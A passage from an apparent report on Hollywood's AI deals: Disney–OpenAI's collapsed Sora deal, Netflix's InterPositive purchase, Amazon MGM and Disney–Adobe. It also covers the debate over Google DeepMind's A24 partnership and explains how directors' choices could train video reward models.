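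Disney would thus have supplied both the characters and the cash. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that OpenAI would pay for the characters at an undisclosed rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) later reported that OpenAI was to pay entirely in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Either way, Disney was betting that OpenAI's shares would rise.

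On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would close Sora, six months after launching the app. The decision apparently surprised Disney, whose staff learned of it 30 minutes after a meeting with OpenAI about Sora ended, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Disney Tourist Blog. The Reuters source called it "a big rug-pull". OpenAI's own staff may have been nearly as surprised. The company had published a 750-word guide to using Sora safely the day before the announcement, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*.

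OpenAI closed the Sora app because it used a lot of computing power and the company wanted to concentrate on coding tools and corporate customers before selling shares to the public. These reasons had little to do with Disney. A large AI developer can treat a film partnership as a minor project and drop it when its priorities change. A24 faces a similar risk because Google has even more money and more other projects, although a research agreement doesn't depend on one app surviving.

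Disney apparently never took a stake in OpenAI, although many accounts say it did. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* says Disney was buying a $1 billion stake, but notes that the agreement wasn't final. WIRED's *A24 Knows You’re Mad About the Google AI Collab* says Disney took a $1 billion stake in Sora, which was a product and had no shares. The Week's *Google* (2026) also refers to Disney's stake in OpenAI.

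*Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* notes that OpenAI said in December that the plan was "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" and board approvals. Reuters and Axios each reported, citing unnamed sources, that no money changed hands, and the *Financial Times* was told that the deal never went ahead. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* also describes the deal as never finalised. Confusion about the deal's status is understandable because both companies had presented the investment as nearly settled.

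### Netflix and InterPositive

On 5 March 2026 Netflix announced that it was buying InterPositive, which the actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. The whole team moved to Netflix, with Affleck as a senior adviser, according to *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Filmmaking Company InterPositive* (Morgan, 2026).

Netflix didn't at first disclose the price of InterPositive. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited unnamed sources who put it at up to $600 million, with a smaller cash payment first and more to follow if InterPositive met performance targets. In July a securities filing reportedly showed $587 million in cash, which SentiSense's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million* takes to mean that little of the price depended on targets. A filing is better evidence than unnamed sources, so $587 million is probably right.

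InterPositive had 16 employees, according to Particle.news' *Netflix Buys Ben Affleck’s AI Startup InterPositive*. Netflix therefore paid

$$\frac{\$587\text{ million}}{16} \approx \$37\text{ million}$$

per employee. The total is nearly eight times what Google reportedly put into A24, for a company with fewer people than A24 Labs. Netflix must have expected either very large savings or a technology that would be hard to build itself, unless it simply overpaid.

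InterPositive's software is used after filming ends. The company trains a model on one production's dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot, so the model learns what that film's actors, sets and lighting look like. An editor can then use the model to change the light in a shot, reframe it, remove a stunt wire or fix a continuity mistake. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) also lists colour adjustment and stresses that the tool isn't for creating a film from scratch.

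This approach avoids much of Lionsgate's problem. The model only has to handle one film at a time, with footage the production already has, and doesn't have to imitate a studio's whole library or revive a franchise. Relighting a performance also raises fewer objections than inventing one, though whether the actors have agreed to such changes still depends on their contracts.

No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* reports that InterPositive isn't a generative AI company. That's fair if it means that users don't generate scenes from text descriptions, but the software still has to generate imagery. It fills in the background when it removes a wire, and it invents scenery the camera never recorded when it widens a shot. The important difference between the two kinds of tool is how much they invent and who checks it. No Film School also noted in March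 that it hadn't yet seen the tools in action, so the $587 million price is much better documented than the results.

### Amazon MGM's AI unit

Amazon owns both a studio and one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses, so it didn't need a partner. Albert Cheng, a veteran entertainment executive, runs a small team at Amazon MGM that develops AI tools to cut costs and speed up production. The team is mostly engineers and scientists, with a smaller creative and business group, The Independent reported in February 2026.

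Amazon's tools are supposed to cover what the company calls the "last mile" between existing AI models and what a director needs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon launches AI Studio to cut film and TV production costs*. The main example is consistency, since a video model that generates each shot separately may change a character's nose or coat buttons from one shot to the next. That hardly matters in a ten-second online clip but ruins a scene. The tools also have to work with the software film crews already use. Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, was among the early testers.

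Amazon planned a closed test with outside partners in March and expected results by May. It doesn't seem to have published any results showing savings in costs or hours of work. At an industry event called AI on the Lot, it announced three animated series and a fund for filmmakers. The fund gives filmmakers money and access to Project Nara, a closed platform with models trained on MGM's IP, The Decoder reports. Amazon hasn't disclosed the size of the grants.

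Each of the three teams had five weeks to make a pilot episode. Cheng said all the projects use human actors and voice talent. Five weeks is very fast for animation, but it is weak evidence of savings without knowing how many people worked on each episode, how long it is and roughly how good it is. Amazon also chose the deadline to show that the method was quick.

One of the three series soon fell through. *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (Masunaga, 2026) reports that Jorge Gutierrez, the creator of *Punky Duck*, withdrew after an online backlash over his use of AI. Amazon said it respected his decision. It had the money, the computers and a large film library, but still lost one of its first three projects because the filmmaker's audience objected. This should worry A24, whose directors and fans care a great deal about its reputation.

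### Deals since June 2026

The largest new agreement is between Disney and Adobe, Belsky's former employer. On 9 November 2026 they announced a multi-year partnership in which Adobe will use its Firefly Foundry service to customise private image and video models with Disney's characters, settings and visual styles. Disney's theme-park designers already use one such model to turn rough sketches into finished concept art, according to *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026).

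The new agreement extends this work to Disney's film studio and the sports network ESPN, according to *Adobe becomes Disney's AI partner to build models on its characters* (Constantin, 2026). Adobe (2026) says the first film projects will be in post-production and visual effects. These are much the same areas as InterPositive's. Adobe is also supplying engineers and researchers.

Disney's deal with Adobe is partly marketing. Adobe becomes an "Official AI Innovation Partner" of Disney, and in its announcement it promises joint publicity at the theme parks and on the cruise ships. The first Disney executive quoted there works in corporate alliances, not film. Neither company has said who pays whom, and Adobe may be paying for the association while Disney pays for the software.

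Disney had planned to let the public generate its characters with AI, but now plans to limit use of the models to its own staff. It still sues AI companies that use its characters without permission. In August 2026 Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were pursuing their copyright suit against the image generator Midjourney, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Emanuel Levy's *Indie Companies* describes an industry that has swung between partnerships and lawsuits, but for Disney the two are compatible because a licence is worth little if anyone can use the characters without one.

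The same month, a Hollywood studios' group signed an AI agreement with ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, according to World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance*. ByteDance also makes video models, so the agreement could significantly affect how the studios work with developers outside the United States.

Google has also been seeking much larger deals than the one with A24. The *Los Angeles Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that it had approached Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal for permission to train its models on their libraries, and was willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. None of the three had agreed at the time. The amount is plausible, because News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024 in a deal that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Star*, and high-quality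 video is scarcer than text.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have made a new deal with a major studio since it closed Sora. Meta hasn't announced an obvious equivalent to the A24 partnership either, although it did something similar in October 2024, when it let filmmakers working with Blumhouse, the horror studio behind *Get Out*, try its video model Movie Gen and give feedback.

### Whether the A24 deal is about IP or training data

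In IndieWire, Brian Welk described the A24 partnership as neither an IP deal nor a data-training deal, a description The Week repeated. Comparison with the other deals supports the first half. Google can't let people generate A24's characters, as OpenAI would have done with Disney's, and Google and A24 haven't announced any joint series like those from Lionsgate and Runway. A24 doesn't have many characters to license anyway. Its fans are loyal to the studio's taste, which is harder to license than a character. The tools that A24 and DeepMind build will be intellectual property too, but Welk presumably meant films and characters.

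In the usual AI training deal, a studio hands over its films and a model learns from them. Lionsgate made such a deal, but A24 reportedly did not. Google's approach to the larger studios also suggests that the A24 deal was not for training on its library, since Google seems prepared to ask for a library directly and pay far more when it wants one. The price difference alone would not prove this, because A24 has only a few hundred films and a licence for them would cost much less than one for Disney's.

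But an AI company can learn from a studio without using its finished films. A director's choices between versions of a storyboard, for example, can serve as preference data (records of which output a person judged better), which DeepMind could use to improve a model. Meta's test with Blumhouse also let it learn from filmmakers without taking their films. It isn't known whether DeepMind will use A24's feedback this way or only discuss it in meetings. Welk's description therefore holds for A24's library, but it hasn't been shown to hold for the judgement of the people who work with the studio.

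Disney's deal with Adobe is probably the closest match to the A24 deal, because in both, a technology company's researchers work with a studio's staff. But Adobe is customising models for Disney's own use, while Google may be free to sell the A24 tools to other studios.

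## The main views on whether Google is a friend or foe to Hollywood

In July 2026 The Week, a magazine that condenses other publications' commentary, asked whether Google was a friend or a foe to Hollywood and quoted five writers. Only John Semley of *Wired* and Brian Welk of IndieWire were clearly writing about the A24 deal. *The future of Hollywood isn't feeding prompts into vanilla gen AI models*, by Charles Pulliam-Moore (2026) of The Verge, reviewed AI films at the Tribeca festival in mid-June, before Google and A24 had announced anything. *Hollywood Studios Quietly Use AI to Alter Movies in Post-Production*, by Jake Kanter of Deadline, covered studios that keep their use of AI secret. Aaron Pruner of CNET described an industry divided over AI, in which Steven Spielberg and Quentin Tarantino look down on it, Martin Scorsese has embraced it, and many people fear for their careers.

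Much of the argument about Google and A24 is therefore about AI in film generally, but someone can oppose the use of AI in film and still support the deal, or the reverse. A director who would never use a video model might still think A24 is sensible to find out what the models can do, and an enthusiast for the technology might think A24 sold its name for too little.

People in Hollywood also have conflicting interests. *The AI revolution* (Guzmán, 2026) quotes Kanter as saying that studios tend to see AI as a way to cut costs, while actors and writers are more ambivalent. A storyboard artist's fee is one of those costs, so AI could save a producer money at the artist's expense.

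### The case that Google is a friend

Nobody at either company has set out the whole argument. Statements by Scott Belsky, Sophia Shin and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, together with Welk's defence of the deal, add up to roughly this:

1. AI tools are coming to film whether or not A24 takes part.
2. Artists get better tools when they help to design them.
3. A24's filmmakers keep control of their films in the meantime.
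4. So filmmakers are better off with A24 working beside DeepMind than with A24 refusing.

Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said the company had used AI in about 300 titles so far this year, according to Semafor's *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival*. Some of those titles may have used it only to clean up a single shot, but the use is too widespread for A24 to stop. A24 could still affect whether directors with serious artistic reputations also adopt the tools, and a refusal might have slowed that down.

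Hassabis said the best way to make tools that help artists is to "work directly with them", in a statement quoted by Attack of the Fanboy. One good example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short about a woman kept awake by noise from the flat above. Connie Qin He, formerly of Pixar, wrote and directed it in collaboration with DeepMind's researchers.

Pulliam-Moore describes how they made it. The production designer, Yingzong Xin, painted concept art on paper and in Photoshop. DeepMind's engineers then trained special versions of Veo and Google's image model, Imagen, on that art so that the output kept Xin's style from one shot to the next. Written descriptions alone didn't give the artists enough control over what happened in a scene, so they made rough animation in Maya, a standard 3D program, and fed it into Veo, which returned a more polished version. Finally, they added details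 generated with both models.

Pulliam-Moore enjoyed the result much more than the films OpenAI brought to the festival. In *Smoked*, Sora-generated wide shots of a Los Angeles wildfire looked a bit cartoonish, and most shots in *Mauvais Soleil* lasted only a few seconds. Pulliam-Moore concluded that large AI companies will most likely build custom models with studios. Google and A24 announced their partnership soon afterwards.

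But The Week's summary leaves out that Pulliam-Moore also called the short "very much a commercial for Google's technology". The film's director now works at DeepMind, according to San Francisco SIGGRAPH, a local computer graphics association. The film shows that artists can get what they want from Veo when DeepMind's engineers rebuild the model around their paintings. Few filmmakers will have that much help, so the benefit to Hollywood depends on how much of the engineers' work ends up in tools that anyone can use.

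The assurances about control all come from A24's side. Shin told *Wired* that A24 isn't keen on the generative AI now appearing in Hollywood films and has no plans to turn its own films and characters into AI tools, according to Shopifreaks' *A24 defends its Google DeepMind AI partnership after fan backlash* (2026). On 1 July, *Hollywood's AI Anxiety on Full Display as Google's A24 Investment Draws Fire* (Dotan, 2026) reported that, according to people close to the studio, artists had pushed to explore the tools and management wasn't forcing AI on anyone. If that's true, it is one of the best points in the deal's favour, because critics who object on behalf of A24's artists would be objecting to something some of those artists asked for, though the claim would be more convincing if a named director confirmed it.

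Shin's line about preferring a seat at the table to the sidelines has become the studio's main defence. In Boardroom's *A24 Built Its Brand on Artists; Now It's Betting on AI* (2026), Will Schube replies that refusing would not have put A24 on the sidelines, because the studio could have led the opposition with its fans behind it. He is right that A24 had that option, but it's doubtful that the studio would have achieved more that way. A studio of A24's size can't stop DeepMind from building film tools by staying away, and DeepMind could have found another partner. A24's influence as a partner isn't secure either, since it lasts only as long as DeepMind cares about keeping the studio happy, and Google has less reason to care now that it has the publicity.

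In the passage that Boardroom quotes, Welk's defence is largely about what A24 gets. He writes that if the studio can help shape the tools and use them early, "all the better for it". Early access is an advantage over other studios, so Google could be a friend to A24 without being a friend to Hollywood as a whole.

### The case that Google is a foe

Critics of the deal mostly begin with how AI companies built their models in the first place. For that reason the exclusion of A24's library, which the studio's defenders often mention, does little to reassure them. Their argument runs roughly like this:

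1. AI companies built generative models from the work of artists and filmmakers without asking them.
2. Studios will use the models to get by with fewer of those same people.
3. A24's good name makes filmmakers and audiences readier to accept the models.
4. So the deal does harm even if A24 itself uses AI with care.

No Film School's *What You Need to Know About A24's Partnership with Google DeepMind* reports that many online critics think A24 has given a "prestigious stamp of approval" to models trained on the work of thousands of artists without their permission. Few other studios could lend such prestige. The film critic Esther Rosenfield told WIRED that A24 has sold "the feeling of being very hip" much as Disney sells nostalgia. Erik Barmack, in *A24, Google DeepMind and the Dangerous Business of Selling Cool*, thinks Google really wanted this credibility.

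Anger about consent goes well beyond Google. The Week mentions an open letter from nearly 1,000 actors, agents and parents against a new clause in Hasbro's contracts for child actors on *Peppa Pig*, which asks them to grant the right to clone their voices with AI. Hasbro is asking for permission, which critics say the developers of video models did not do.

Semley's article in WIRED warns that AI could eliminate entry-level work and threaten writers' rooms. Schube cites a survey of 300 people in the industry, published in 2024, three-quarters of whom said AI had helped their companies cut, reduce or merge jobs. The study estimated that AI would adversely affect nearly 204,000 positions over the following three years, which are now almost over. The estimate doesn't predict 204,000 redundancies, because "adversely affect" can mean less pay or duller duties, and it provides little evidence about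 A24's part in any job losses.

The claim that Google benefits from A24's good name ties the argument to this deal, but it may be the weakest. A24's approval helps Google only if it makes people think better of Google, and many fans first reacted by thinking worse of A24. If that lasts, Google will have damaged the reputation it wanted to borrow. The claim is also in some tension with the complaint that A24 has no real influence over DeepMind, because the more valuable A24's approval is to Google, the more A24 could have demanded in return.

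*Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* (Howard, 2026) quotes a different warning, from the filmmaker and actress Justine Bateman. She told A24's directors to expect changes to their films "against your wishes", and pointed to the version of *The Wizard of Oz* at the Sphere in Las Vegas. Google helped extend the film's images to fit the venue's enormous screen, and the new version included the faces of company executives. This is a real example of AI altering a classic, but Warner Bros., which owns the film, had agreed to the project. Google could not have changed it alone, and nothing known about the A24 deal gives Google power over A24's films. Directors worried about this should look first at what their contract with A24 allows the studio to do.

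### What Kane Parsons objected to

Reports of the backlash nearly always quote Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of *Backrooms*. He told *The Australian* that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could. The Express Tribune's *'Backrooms' director Kane Parsons says AI 'defeats the purpose' of filmmaking* (2026) reported the remarks on 4 June, 18 days before Google and A24 announced their partnership. Parsons was talking about generative AI in general, and he doesn't seem to have commented on the deal since. Gonzalez writes that "some of A24's own filmmakers" have criticised AI, but gives only Parsons as an example.

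Dunn reports in *'Backrooms' Director Kane Parsons Says Using AI 'Defeats the Purpose' of Filmmaking* that Parsons can imagine AI making some visual effects work less laborious, but finds that hard to discuss objectively at the moment because of the harm the technology is already doing. He also called generative AI "a symptom of a broader cultural and economic rot", and wants to make art about it without using it.

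Parsons explained his objection more fully on Matt Belloni's podcast, in a passage that appears in The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking*. He likes to look for small details that someone deliberately placed in the background of a shot. Once he learns that generative AI filled in one detail, he stops looking, because any other detail might be just as arbitrary. A little AI can therefore spoil a whole film for him, including the parts that people made.

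This objection applies fully to a tool that adds scenery to a finished shot. It applies much less to a storyboard, which the audience never sees and the crew replaces with real sets and actors. But The Bulwark's critic extends it to storyboards too. Scorsese taught himself to think in shots by drawing them as a boy, and the critic doubts that another Scorsese would emerge if software did the drawing. Many directors can't draw, though, and have always relied on someone else to do it.

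Parsons's career is relevant to the claim that AI will let newcomers without money make films. Fortune (2026) describes him as exactly the kind of creator the technology's supporters have in mind. But he taught himself visual effects on a poor laptop with Blender, a free 3D program, and went on to make A24's biggest hit. His success shows that a newcomer can overcome a lack of money without AI, although AI might still help others, since few people have his talent or patience.

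The best-known opposing view from an A24 director also predates the deal. Darren Aronofsky, who made *The Whale* for the studio, was already working with DeepMind in 2025. That June, in the Financial Times' *Could AI make a Scorsese movie?*, he recalled asking Hassabis how long it would be before AI prompts could produce a masterpiece on Scorsese's level. Hassabis wasn't sure it would ever happen. Aronofsky was still excited by the images and expected somebody to find a new way of telling stories with them. A24's directors have said little in public about the partnership since it was announced, so neither side can fairly claim to speak for them.

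### The case that the deal matters little

Dotan calls the announcement "fairly innocuous" and the purists' anger understandable but misplaced. The terms of the deal lend support to this view. Google probably owns one or two per cent of A24, it reportedly can't use the library, and either side can work with others. nss magazine adds that $75 million is fairly standard compared with the studio's other recent funding rounds. If the deal gives Google no control and no access to A24's films, and the partners haven't released a product, then it hasn't yet changed how anyone in Hollywood works. Anger about AI in film would be better directed at the companies that are using far more of it.

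The A.V. Club points out that A24's films had already used some AI before the Google deal, most famously *The Brutalist*, whose makers used it to improve the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. No Film School's *What A24's New AI Partnership With Google Could Mean for Filmmakers* suggests that, for now, the deal is probably no more than a partnership between two brands that want to get ahead.

In *A24 Against Itself*, Drăgan (2026) asks why this deal caused such a stir when Scorsese was openly planning to use AI in his own work. One reason may be that fans expected more of A24 than of other companies. Salon (2026) is unsympathetic and tells film lovers to accept that no studio is their ally.

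This view judges the deal mostly by its money and terms. If Google wants acceptance among filmmakers, a small stake in the right studio could help more than a larger stake elsewhere. The research can also grow. Howard notes that DeepMind had worked with individual filmmakers before but never with a whole studio. If the partnership produces tools that DeepMind then offers everywhere, people will remember June 2026 as the start of a larger change, but Dotan will have been right if it produces a storyboard program that only A24 uses.

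The view that the deal is minor also doesn't directly conflict with the other two, because it concerns the size of the effect rather than whether the effect is good or bad. Someone can believe that video models are a disaster for film crews and still think A24's contract with Google will make almost no difference to those crews.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

More facts about the deal could not settle some of these disputes. Scorsese, now an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs, compares its image software to the 3D in *Hugo* and the de-aging in *The Irishman*, and sees it as another way to show colleagues what he has in mind. The Bulwark's critic thinks that working out the shots by hand is part of being an artist. The two could agree on everything the software does and still disagree about whether a director should use it.

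People also disagree about whether it is wrong to use a model that a company trained without permission. Some argue that A24 can't undo the training by refusing to use the model, so it may as well benefit from it. Others argue that using the model rewards the company for training it without permission. Whether Google needed permission is partly a legal question, but many critics would object even if a court ruled for Google.

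Some disagreements that sound moral depend heavily on facts. IATSE, the union that represents film crews, accepts AI as a tool for its members so long as it doesn't cost them jobs, according to Duke University. The petition *End A24's partnership with Google to Develop AI tools* asserts that AI will undermine artists' employment even when studios use it only for things like storyboards. If the petitioners are right, the union has a reason to oppose A24's tools that it may otherwise lack. For *The Limits of Disruption*, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve visual effects workers and studied 26 news articles. They argue that current debates often overstate how far AI replaces creative labour. But the articles date from the first half of 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since.

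Other people just use the word "AI" differently. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes how Deadline got into trouble over a headline implying that Gregg Araki had used AI in the film *I Want Your Sex*. The technology was a kind of audio processing that long predates chatbots. Belsky's promise that A24's tools won't resemble "prompted generation" is similarly ambiguous. It would still allow software that relights a face or generates the edge of a set, and Parsons would object to the generated set.

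Five factual questions could still change a fair-minded person's view of Google:

| Question | An answer in Google's favour | An answer against it |
|---|---|---|
| What does Google gain from A24? | Advice that improves tools for all filmmakers | Mostly A24's good name, with little change to the tools |
| Who loses work? | Few people, because studios make more films with the same crews | Storyboard artists, effects workers and others, because studios make the same films with fewer people |
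| Whose films trained Google's models? | Those of people who agreed to it | Those of people who had no say |
| Who decides which films come out? | Studios and filmmakers, as before | Google, or studio staff who are afraid of offending it |
| What do audiences accept? | Films whose makers are open about using AI | Only films whose makers hide it |

Google could answer the question about training immediately by publishing a list of the data used to train Veo. The effect on jobs will take years to measure, and even then it will be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in Hollywood.

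## What Google DeepMind gains from a studio partner

Google could gain five things from A24: expert feedback on its models, early use of its tools by filmmakers, a share of the studio's good reputation, more demand for its paid tools and computing, and a profit on its stake. Google probably wanted the feedback and the reputation most. A24 is too small for the sales or the profit to matter much to Google, and the studio's directors may decide not to use the tools.

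### Google's video models and their weaknesses

DeepMind has two families of video models. Veo is the older one, and Google Cloud still offers Veo 3.1, which makes clips of four, six or eight seconds. Gemini Omni, which arrived in May 2026, accepts text, pictures, sound and video, and users can edit a clip by describing the changes they want. Google says Omni is replacing Veo in the Gemini app. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the November version makes clips of up to 15 seconds, up from 10.

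Filmmakers mostly use these models through Flow, Google's AI filmmaking tool. The models are also available in Google Vids, a simpler video editor, and developers can build them into their own software.

DeepMind also makes a world model called Genie, which generates virtual worlds a user can move around in, like those in a video game. A director could in principle use Genie to walk through an imaginary set and look for camera positions. But when DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025, its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and neither company has said that A24 will use it.

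Omni makes impressive single clips. It ranked first for video generation and second for editing on Video Arena, where people vote between models' outputs, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists complex motion, accurate lettering and consistency throughout edits as remaining problems. In its own tests, the video software company invideo also found that requests for a new camera angle often failed and distorted the layout of the scene, and that shots with several people speaking were weak, according to its *What is Gemini Omni Flash and what can it do*.

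These faults matter more in a film than the 15-second limit does. Shots in modern films last about five seconds on average, so most would fit in one clip. The harder task is making people and settings match from one shot to the next, which Amazon's tools are also meant to do. By Google's own assessment, the November version keeps characters, props and settings more consistent between shots.

### What DeepMind learned from earlier films

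*Dear Upstairs Neighbors* is the best-documented case of filmmakers helping DeepMind with such problems. According to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, the customised Veo learned to draw Ada, the heroine, in the right style from just a few images. But when the team relied on typed descriptions, her movement was "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre".

The timing of a facial expression is hard to put into words, but the rough animation they fed into Veo instead could show it. An adjustable setting in this video-to-video method controls how closely the result follows the animator's version.

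Ada's design has a puff of hair and a messy bun that must always be visible in outline and never cover her face. A solid 3D model can't follow that rule from every angle, because the rule only makes sense in a flat drawing. The customised Veo kept the outline correct by changing the shape of the hair as her head turned. When one shot needed more hair, a researcher marked a rough area and Veo added a tuft there.

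Every final shot took more than one generation, and the team criticised each one in daily reviews over several rounds. For a hallucination of a howling dog, they had Veo animate a painting, but the first result looked too much like a photograph. They switched to the customised Veo and moved the shot back and forth between the model and ordinary editing software until they were happy.

Finally, the researchers used Veo to upscale the finished shots to 4K, a cinema resolution, and adjusted the model after the artists complained about details. Google then offered a 4K upscaling tool in Flow. This is the clearest case of work on the film becoming part of a product, although Google doesn't say how much the artists' criticism shaped the public version.

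DeepMind had also worked with Primordial Soup, Darren Aronofsky's company, on Eliza McNitt's short film *Ancestra*. In *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* (Lane, 2026), a Google vice president describes two techniques that came out of the film, one for keeping a character's appearance consistent and one for making a generated shot follow a complicated camera movement. Both address weaknesses that Omni still has, so DeepMind has good reason to want more such productions.

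A24 could give DeepMind's tools a harder test, because its films are longer than *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* and its directors, unlike that film's, don't work for Google. An independent director with a release date would probably be less patient with a tool that fails, which would make their criticism more useful.

### How a director's choices could train a model

On *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, researchers watched artists struggle and built better tools. DeepMind could also train a model directly on a record of directors' choices, a method called preference training. Google has not disclosed using it with A24. It would work roughly like this:

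1. A director asks for a shot, and the video model offers several versions.
2. The director picks one. Picking one of four gives three comparisons, because the chosen version beats each of the others.
3. Researchers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each version a score.
4. They tune the video model so that it produces high-scoring versions more often.

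The third step often uses a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two versions, the probability that the director prefers $a$ is

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Suppose a director is choosing between two versions of a kitchen at night, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the director picks the first is

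$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73.$$

In training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the version the director chose. If the director picks the first version, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the director picks the second, it is $-\ln 0.27\approx 1.31$, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the scores. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

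The formula simplifies how people choose. It assumes that an option's quality doesn't depend on the alternatives, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains for still images. A director may choose a version because it cuts well with the next shot, so researchers would have to show the reward model the surrounding scene too. The formula also doesn't allow for ties. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), video reward models trained this way often give quite different scores to clips that people judged equally good. To address this, the paper adds "tie" as a third possible answer.

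*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested preference training on qualities a filmmaker would care about. The researchers wrote about 20,000 requests, many specifying details such as a low camera angle or cool colours, and had four video models answer each one, producing about 80,000 clips. Experts compared pairs of clips on 15 criteria, including lighting, composition and whether objects kept their shape. About 19,000 pairs were used for training and 2,500 for testing.

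Their reward model compares two clips directly and picks the better one, rather than giving each a separate Bradley-Terry score. The more detailed version agreed with the experts on 69.4% of the test pairs, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier aesthetic model and about 50% for guessing. It was still unreliable, changing its answer in 21% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the clips.

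Han and colleagues then used it to tune Wan2.2, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained the model further on sample clips, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. When experts compared clips from before and after, they saw improvement in about 45% of cases, mostly in lighting, colour or composition. The rest were about the same or worse. So preference training can make a video model's output look more cinematic, but the gain is modest and does little for continuity across a whole film.

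A24's directors could supply a useful amount of such data. A 100-minute film with five-second shots has 1,200 shots. If a director chose one of four AI versions for every shot, that would give

$$1{,}200\times 3=3{,}600\text{ comparisons},$$

and five or six films would match the training set of Han and colleagues. In practice a director would probably use AI for far fewer shots, but storyboards could produce a similar number of choices.

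DeepMind doesn't need a film studio to get comparisons, though. Han and colleagues thank six experts, most of them at art academies. At a hypothetical $10 per comparison, 19,000 pairs would cost $190,000, or about a quarter of 1% of what Google reportedly invested. A24 can offer directors who make decisions they will have to live with and explain their reasons, which is harder to buy.

Those explanations may be more useful than the choices. Han and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand the experts' brief reasons into full explanations, but it sometimes described faults that weren't there, such as damaged colours in a normal clip. They suggest that explanations written entirely by experts might improve the reward model.

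The directors' strong personal styles create another difficulty. If one director always prefers dark shots and another bright ones, a single reward model trained on both will score dark and bright shots about equally, which helps neither director. Preference training can also make a model's output more uniform. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a score for the variety of a model's clips fell from 58.6 to 52.4 after tuning with one reward model and to 29.5 with another. The paper's own method, which doesn't train a reward model, raised the score to 64.4.

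DeepMind could avoid averaging directors' preferences by training a separate reward model for each director. That would suit A24 better, but Google would have less to use in a product for everyone else.

### Whether feedback counts as data

The deal reportedly keeps A24's data from Google, yet Google says the partnership gives DeepMind "invaluable feedback and guidance from leading artists". These claims are consistent if the data means films and the feedback means conversation, but that distinction is harder to maintain once directors use DeepMind's software, because using it produces records.

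The reports don't make clear how much of A24's data is off limits to Google. According to Cabili's summary of the *Journal*, the deal excludes A24's library and other "content data". Howard quotes *Variety* as saying that Google gets no access to "A24's content library or its data". The exclusion may cover only finished work and related files if "its" refers to the library, but it could cover nearly everything the studio records if "its" refers to A24.

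| Material | What DeepMind could learn from it | Does the reported exclusion cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished films and series | How A24's films look, move and sound | Yes |
| Scripts, sketches and footage for a new film | How a director plans and shoots a scene | Probably, though they aren't in the library yet |
| Prompts | What directors ask for | Unclear |
| Chosen and rejected versions | What directors prefer | Unclear |
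| Corrections | What was wrong and how to fix it | Unclear |
| Comments in meetings | Which tools are missing or annoying | Probably not |

Prompts, rejected shots and corrections are all data in the ordinary sense once a computer stores them. Corrections may be the most valuable, because they give a model a "before" and an "after" to learn from without a reward model. A24 may never have thought of the rejected shots as its content, since Google's model made them and the studio didn't want them. It can't count on copyright to protect them either, because American law covers only what a human author contributed. A24 would need a clear promise in the contract to protect them.

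Software contracts often include a feedback clause that lets the supplier use a customer's suggestions freely, and separate rules for the customer's files. If A24's contract works this way, DeepMind could act on a director's complaint that windows change position between shots, but it would need permission to train on the shots. That seems the most likely arrangement, but it is a guess.

No Film School raises the worry that filmmakers who use the tools will be training Google's AI for free. Whether A24's directors will do so depends mainly on the items marked "unclear" in the table. A24 could answer most of the question without publishing the whole contract by saying whether DeepMind may train on the studio's prompts, choices and corrections.

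A24's feedback is useful to DeepMind even if DeepMind may use only what people say in meetings. Researchers developed the video-to-video method in *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* after seeing that typing was the wrong way to direct a performance. That lesson applies to any film, and DeepMind can keep applying it even if it is barred from using A24's files.

### Getting filmmakers used to Google's tools

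Google also benefits if directors learn its tools before a competitor's. No Film School argues that young directors who use Google's video models at A24 will keep those working methods as their careers develop. Other software companies would then have to make their products work with Google's, which would make Google's harder to avoid.

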